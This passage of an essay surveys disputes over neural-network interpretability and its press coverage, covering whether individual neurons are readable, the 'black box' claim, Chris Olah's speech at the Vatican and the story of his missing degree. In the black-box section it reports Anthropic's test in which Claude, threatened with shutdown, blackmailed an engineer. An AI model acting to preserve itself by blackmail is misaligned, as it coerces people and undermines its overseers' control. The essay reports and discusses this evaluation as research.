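The next challenge came from Nick Cammarata, who thought the field had been too pessimistic. He had worked with Olah on Circuits at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that first led them to sparse autoencoders.

The most famous piece of that evidence was a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such neurons by "superposition", in which a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so researchers have to untangle it before they can interpret it. Cammarata now blames weak research tools and ordinary faults in InceptionV1, the network that Olah's dog-head example came from. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer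 had seemed interpretable. Cammarata says that with later design improvements, and the same network size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

For language models the dispute concerns the neurons in layers called MLPs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each of these neurons has a fixed output direction. When it fires, it adds that direction, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Together the neurons in one such layer add

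a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w its direction. This has the same form as the sum that a sparse autoencoder produces. In effect the network already contains a dictionary that it learned for itself, and the argument is about whether people can read the entries.

Several groups now think individual neurons can mostly be interpreted. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Part 1 of Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability", published in November, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons could be described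 concisely and their firing predicted. There are exceptions, including a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a different function related to tornadoes.

In practical tests, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and detected harmful text better than a keyword search. The neurons were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is much the same weakness that autoencoder features showed in DeepMind's test.

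In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the sparsity results generalise. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model they tested, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. The author is little known, and the test doesn't measure whether a neuron has one meaning. If the numbers hold up, though, researchers have far more neurons to interpret for each token in a larger model, however readable each neuron is.

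In 2024 Levy repeated Anthropic's comparison of neurons to letters, which gave readers the idea that single neurons are meaningless. That now looks doubtful. If Cammarata is right, many neurons are more like words. The 2024 features can still be real, because Templeton and colleagues decomposed the running total between layers, where the outputs of many neurons are mixed. A feature there could combine several neurons that each do something narrower.

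Some coverage of Cammarata's essay erred the other way and overstated its results. The headline of Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* (2026) ("Overturning everything!") says that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but the essay's introduction gives that figure for the last layer of an image network. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) ("Is AI about to crack the AI black box?") is more careful, with a question in the headline and a figure of 90%. But Cammarata's 90% counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If the two were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side.

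### "Nobody knows how AI works"

While researchers argued about how much they understood, a simpler claim was spreading that "nobody understands how large language models work", as Anthropic's information sheet for business customers puts it. In April 2025 Amodei wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn this and are right to be concerned. In June Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) took up the theme, using the blackmail test as its example, and told readers that Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious". Axios had turned Amodei's point about how models work into a claim about a dangerous machine's motives.

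The US government's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It says that technologists know how language models work at a high level but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for research on interpretability. It's not clear that Amodei or Axios influenced the plan, since officials could have heard the same thing from researchers directly. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It. Nanda publicly rejected the claim.

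Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, accuses the industry of profiting from the mystery around its models. Salvaggio's main example is also the blackmail test. Anthropic's testers threatened Claude with shutdown, gave it a compromising fact about an engineer, and left it only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. A program that continues text in keeping with its prompt will often produce blackmail in that situation, and Salvaggio sees no inner moral reasoning to explain. In Salvaggio's view, talk of an unknowable mind makes the product seem more impressive and draws attention away from information companies could disclose immediately, such as training data and system prompts, the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. Years earlier, campaigners had used "black box" to describe this kind of secrecy, for example in automated loan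 decisions.

Salvaggio is right that disclosure and interpretability are different, and that a company can pursue interpretability while neglecting disclosure. But the essay concedes that Amodei was "speaking accurately" about the inner workings of connected neurons. The setup of the blackmail test also doesn't fully explain its result. Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air that an outside critic suspected Claude was merely playing a part in a corny thriller, rebuilt the scenario to be much more realistic, and found just as much blackmail.

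*A.I. Isn't People*, a February 2026 issue of the newsletter Today in Tabs, objects more bluntly. It quotes Lewis-Kraus's sentence that language models are black boxes and calls it false, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working language model in 200 lines of Python. That code shows how to train and run a model, but it doesn't contain what a large model learns. The Action Plan's wording is better than either the newsletter's or Lewis-Kraus's, because it separates the general method from the reasons for a particular output.

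Academics, as well as companies with something to sell, say that language models are poorly understood. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares building a language model to growing a tomato plant, since a gardener waters and weeds without knowing how the plant works. Naomi Saphra, also at Harvard at the time, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "we don't know what makes a language model tick". But researchers can trace some circuits and steer some behaviour, so "nobody understands" is a poor summary of the field. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Amodei as saying that "maybe" 3% is understood. That figure is a guess, but it makes clear that understanding is a matter of degree.

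To find out whether the coverage changed public beliefs, someone would have to ask people the same questions before and after they read it, and also ask similar people who didn't read it. Individual reactions show only what a reader can take from the coverage. Wladawsky-Berger took from Whang's article that neural networks are black boxes even to the people who build them. He then explained interpretability using an IBM guide, which is largely about giving users reasons to trust a decision in medicine or finance. Olah's attempt to reverse-engineer the network is a different project, but a reader of Wladawsky-Berger's blog post could easily confuse the two.

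## Olah at the Vatican and the story of his missing degree, 2026

For most of the previous decade, journalists had written about Olah's research and quoted him to explain it. In 2026, two stories focused on Olah himself. In May he spoke beside the Pope at the Vatican, and in November Anthropic's stock market listing prompted a viral story about how he had succeeded without a degree.

### The speech of 25 May

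Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 25 May 2026. According to *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV's Magnifica Humanitas*, a guide from the Catholic publisher Ascension Press, an encyclical is the highest ordinary form of papal teaching, and this is the first one entirely about AI. Leo treats AI as the great social question of the age, as Leo XIII treated industrial capitalism in 1891. Olah, an atheist, spoke at the presentation as the Vatican's guest.

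*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026) opens with an admission that every leading AI lab, "including Anthropic", works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. Olah named the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitics, and pride and ambition. In his view, good intentions don't remove these pressures, so the world needs critics who are free of them and who "will tell the labs when we are failing".

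Olah could have taken this argument further. If incentives always influence what people at a lab do, they also influence which invitations its founders accept and what they say there. By his own reasoning, nobody should treat the speech as proof of Anthropic's good character.

He also thought that computer scientists lack the right expertise for some of the questions. He compared making a model to bringing a fictional character to life. Mathematics and programming make this possible, but they can't settle what character to choose or how it should treat people. He asked the Church for help with three problems in particular:

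- AI may displace human labour on a very large scale, and a handful of rich countries do most of the development. Nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains with the rest of the world.
- Nobody knows what a good life will look like for people and families once AI models are everywhere.
- Nobody is sure what the models are.

Olah repeated his longtime comparison between aeroplanes, which engineers understand because they designed every part, and AI models, which "are grown". This is a fair description of training. Leo uses nearly the same image in the encyclical, calling current AI systems "more 'cultivated' than 'built'". *Reify This*, an Ideas Letter essay on the encyclical's language, traces the metaphor to Olah. That is plausible, because Amodei had credited him with the saying in "The Urgency of Interpretability". But other researchers use similar images, such as Wattenberg's tomato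 plant, so the Pope's drafters could have found it elsewhere.

### Joy, fear and paragraph 99

Near the end, Olah made his most disputed remark, saying that his team keeps finding things inside models that are "mysterious, even unsettling". These included structures that resemble findings in human neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added that he didn't know what this meant.

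A state "functionally" mirrors fear if it does the same job in a model that fear does in a person. As an invented example, suppose that one pattern of activity appears whenever a user describes a danger, and that turning it up makes the model's answers more cautious. Researchers could show by steering, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, that the pattern works somewhat like fear, but this would not show whether the model feels afraid.

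Olah described no experiments in the speech, so his listeners couldn't judge how close the resemblance is. By "evidence of introspection" he may have meant tests like Lindsey's, in which newer models could vaguely report that something odd had happened inside them. His audience of cardinals may have taken the phrase to mean much more than that.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) is firmer in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 99, he warns against "equating this type of 'intelligence' with that of human beings" and writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He also denies that they have experiences or "feel joy or pain", as Tangermann noted in *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They're Finding "Unsettling" Things* on the technology site Futurism.

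Tangermann thought Olah seemed to contradict the Pope. Olah and the Pope could both be right, because a system could have states that work like fear without feeling anything. But they disagree about which questions are still open, since Leo treats the question of machine feeling as answered, while Olah asked the Church for "ongoing discernment" about the nature of the models.

NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported that Olah had "dropped a bombshell" and treated a slip of the tongue as significant. Speaking about the findings, he said "worries", then corrected himself to "warrants ongoing discernment", the wording in the published text. Someone reading from a script can easily confuse "worries" with "warrants". He had also just called the findings unsettling, so he was not hiding his concern.

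### Conscience of the industry, or its salesman

Quiroz-Gutierrez's profile in Fortune, published on 3 June, is the friendliest of the longer accounts. Its headline describes Olah as "the atheist Anthropic cofounder" whom the Pope chose to tell the technology industry that it can't govern itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez presents him as an unlikely guest with an honest message and doesn't mention the remark about joy and fear. He also misstates Olah's opening admission in a way that softens it. Olah said that AI companies' incentives can get in the way of doing the right thing, but Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrases him as saying that the companies "must be sure" they are doing it.

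Fortune and Futurism both overstated how far the speech called for regulation. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, Olah warned that outside critics "must supervise the industry", and in Tangermann's, he asked churches, scholars and governments to "intervene to set rules". In the published text, Olah asked these groups to look closely, to criticise and to "push events in a better direction". He did not ask for rules or supervisors, and a company can welcome what he did ask for without giving up any power.

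In the opinion article *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, Wagman (2026) bases that agreement partly on statements by Anthropic's Amodei, who had said that AI companies are themselves the next tier of risk and that leaders like him shouldn't decide the technology's future. Leo called for regulation outright, so he and Olah agreed more clearly about the problem than about the remedy.

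Wired took more interest in what each side gained. *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope's AI Encyclical Presentation* (2026) describes the invitation as the result of years of effort by the Vatican to deal directly with the AI industry. It calls the alliance "unprecedented", but also reports that Microsoft and IBM had joined the Pontifical Academy for Life in promoting ethical principles for AI in 2020. The article is more convincing about what Anthropic gained. Anthropic sells Claude partly on trust, so a public association with the Pope has "enormous reputational value" for it.

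Corey Quinn, a cloud computing commentator, put the objection more rudely, calling the encyclical "the single greatest act of vendor lobbying I have ever seen" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the Pope had turned the technical limitations of a company's product into a spiritual treatise. The passage about "cultivated" systems is the best evidence for this, but the rest of the encyclical doesn't fit the charge well. Leo wants AI "disarmed", criticises its carbon footprint and warns against a few private companies controlling the technology. Anthropic would probably have left those parts out if it had written the encyclical. Still, it could gain from standing next to the Pope without influencing the text, even while he criticised its industry.

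Tangermann complains that Anthropic "appears to want it both ways", building models it considers potentially dangerous while sending people to Rome to ask for oversight. He adds that the US government was using Anthropic's AI in a war in the Middle East, although Leo writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". The main point in the company's favour, which Tangermann also reports, is that Amodei had tried to limit the Pentagon's use of the models and the White House had responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had therefore been penalised for acting on at least one of its principles. That doesn't answer the broader complaint, and neither does Olah's candour about incentives, since a lab can admit to a conflict of interest and carry on as before.

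People who want AI to develop faster object to this kind of speech for the opposite reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Olah with the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" treated talk of ethics and safety in technology as part of a campaign to demoralise people. Olah's request for more critics was far from that view, which is influential in his own industry.

### The Register's objection

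The harshest response to Olah's remarks about the models was *Anthropic co-founder hallucinates ghost in the machine*, an opinion piece that Claburn (2026) published in The Register two days after the speech. He wrote that the idea of AI mystery "in the spiritual sense" is "just hot garbage". He also rejected the claim that models grow, joking that this would be true only if the water that cools data centres nourished them, and argued that training isn't organic just because it is hard to understand. He thought the systems stay mysterious partly because the companies won't disclose where they got their training data.

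Olah wasn't claiming a spiritual mystery when he said that models remain "in important ways mysterious even to those of us who train them". The people who train them already know what data they used. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about disclosure. In both cases, publishing the data would be useful to outsiders but wouldn't explain what the model's connections do. The joke about cooling water also relies on a literal reading of "grown", which Olah can't have intended.

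Claburn's criticism of the word "inheritance" is stronger. Olah had said that models grow on "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech". An inheritance is something people leave to others, but Anthropic collected its training text without asking most of those who wrote it. Claburn notes that Anthropic and its rivals face more than 100 lawsuits. "Grown" is misleading in a similar but milder way, because it can suggest that nobody chose a model's behaviour. Olah partly corrected this when he spoke of "what character we choose".

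Claburn also wrote that taxes already provide a way to share the gains from AI. They work better within a country than between countries, however, and Olah was worried mainly about people in poor countries, whose governments can't tax a company's profits in California. Claburn's more practical suggestion was that Anthropic, if it wanted outside control, could press for government regulation without waiting for the Church.

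### Leaving university

The Fortune profile also brought the story of Olah's missing degree to more readers. He left the University of Toronto at 18, about a year into a mathematics degree. According to 80,000 Hours, he left to help defend an acquaintance who faced "bogus criminal charges". Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* ("$20 billion… the most expensive AI blog in history") from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that the acquaintance was accused of terrorism because of amateur chemistry equipment. A court later cleared the acquaintance. Olah had planned to take only a year off, and he said afterwards that he hadn't been much help.

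In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant from the investor Peter Thiel's programme for young people who stay out of university. He first worked on 3D printing and design software. In 2013 he came across deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, at seminars run by Michael Nielsen, a physicist who was writing a textbook on neural networks. Nielsen became his informal mentor.

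That same year Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal, was looking for doctoral students, and Olah wrote to him. Jay reports that Bengio tried to get Olah into graduate study without a bachelor's degree. Olah decided against it and toured laboratories giving talks about his work instead. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, heard one of the talks and wanted him as an intern.

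Dean told the rest of the story in November 2026, in posts on X that Jay quotes in Chinese translation. Google's internship staff asked which university Olah attended, and Dean had to explain that Olah held a fellowship for leaving university. They asked whether Olah could at least work legally in California. He couldn't yet, so Dean suggested they find him a non-student visa. Dean is a good witness because he did the hiring, but he was telling a funny story more than ten years later and may have tidied up the dialogue.

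### From podcast topic to viral tale

In 2021, 80,000 Hours devoted an episode to Olah's path without a degree and asked whether other people should copy it. The general press took longer to cover it. TIME left it out in 2024, and Levy mentioned it only in passing in Wired in 2025. By June 2026 it was part of how Fortune framed its profile, where Quiroz-Gutierrez calls Olah's presence at the Vatican "as unlikely as the journey that led him there". The profile covers the year at Toronto and the fellowship but omits the court case, which makes Olah look like a typical founder who left college to build something.

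Quiroz-Gutierrez put Olah's fortune at just under $8 billion. In October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the company's filing that each founder held about 240 million shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 19 November. At that price, 240 million shares are worth $19.9 billion, which matches the headline figure in CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, which makes each stake worth $23.3 billion. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* rounds to $24 billion. These are paper fortunes, and the founders have promised to give most of the money away.

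Within days, a post on X credited Olah's success to having no degrees and one excellent blog. Dean shared it and congratulated Olah, his former intern. Other users called the site a "$17.8 billion blog" and joked that nobody should bet against an AI researcher who dropped out.

The blog deserves some credit. Olah drew clear diagrams of ideas that most papers obscured with notation, and Jay counts more than 3,600 academic citations of his most famous post, "Understanding LSTM Networks", about a type of network then widely used for language. But the dates don't fit the story, because that post appeared on 27 August 2015 and Olah was already an intern at Google by June. Bengio had tried to recruit him in 2013, and the earliest post that Jay describes dates from April 2014. Olah's early posts may have helped him at Google, but the people who gave him opportunities had met him, heard him speak,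 or at least exchanged emails with him.

The blog explains Olah's fortune even less well, because his wealth comes from co-founding Anthropic, and co-founders with degrees became about as rich on the same day. The seven founders hold nearly identical stakes, and most of them went to leading universities such as Stanford, Harvard and MIT, according to VnExpress' *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (2026) ("The educational background of Anthropic's seven billionaire founders").

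Olah had given his own account in a 2020 essay, "Do I Need to Go to University?", which he published because so many young people had written to him for advice. In it he says that he has had some success as a researcher without a degree, and he stresses luck and the mentors who helped him. The rest of the record supports this. Nielsen taught him, and Bengio and Dean both tried to get him past rules that would have kept him out.

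Jay uses the essay to correct the viral version but overcorrects, saying Olah simply tells most young people to go to university. Olah's advice in the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* was more conditional. He suggested that people will probably do well on a fellowship or a year off if they can support themselves financially and have already completed a large project of their own purely because they wanted to. He said others will find it much harder.

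In the same interview, he attributed his early success to an unusual combination of skills, since he understood machine learning and could draw. He wasn't an exceptional artist, but illustrating difficult ideas well required both skills. He also recalled that the adults around him "came around" to his decision once he had the $100,000 from the fellowship, which was itself a much rarer credential than a degree.
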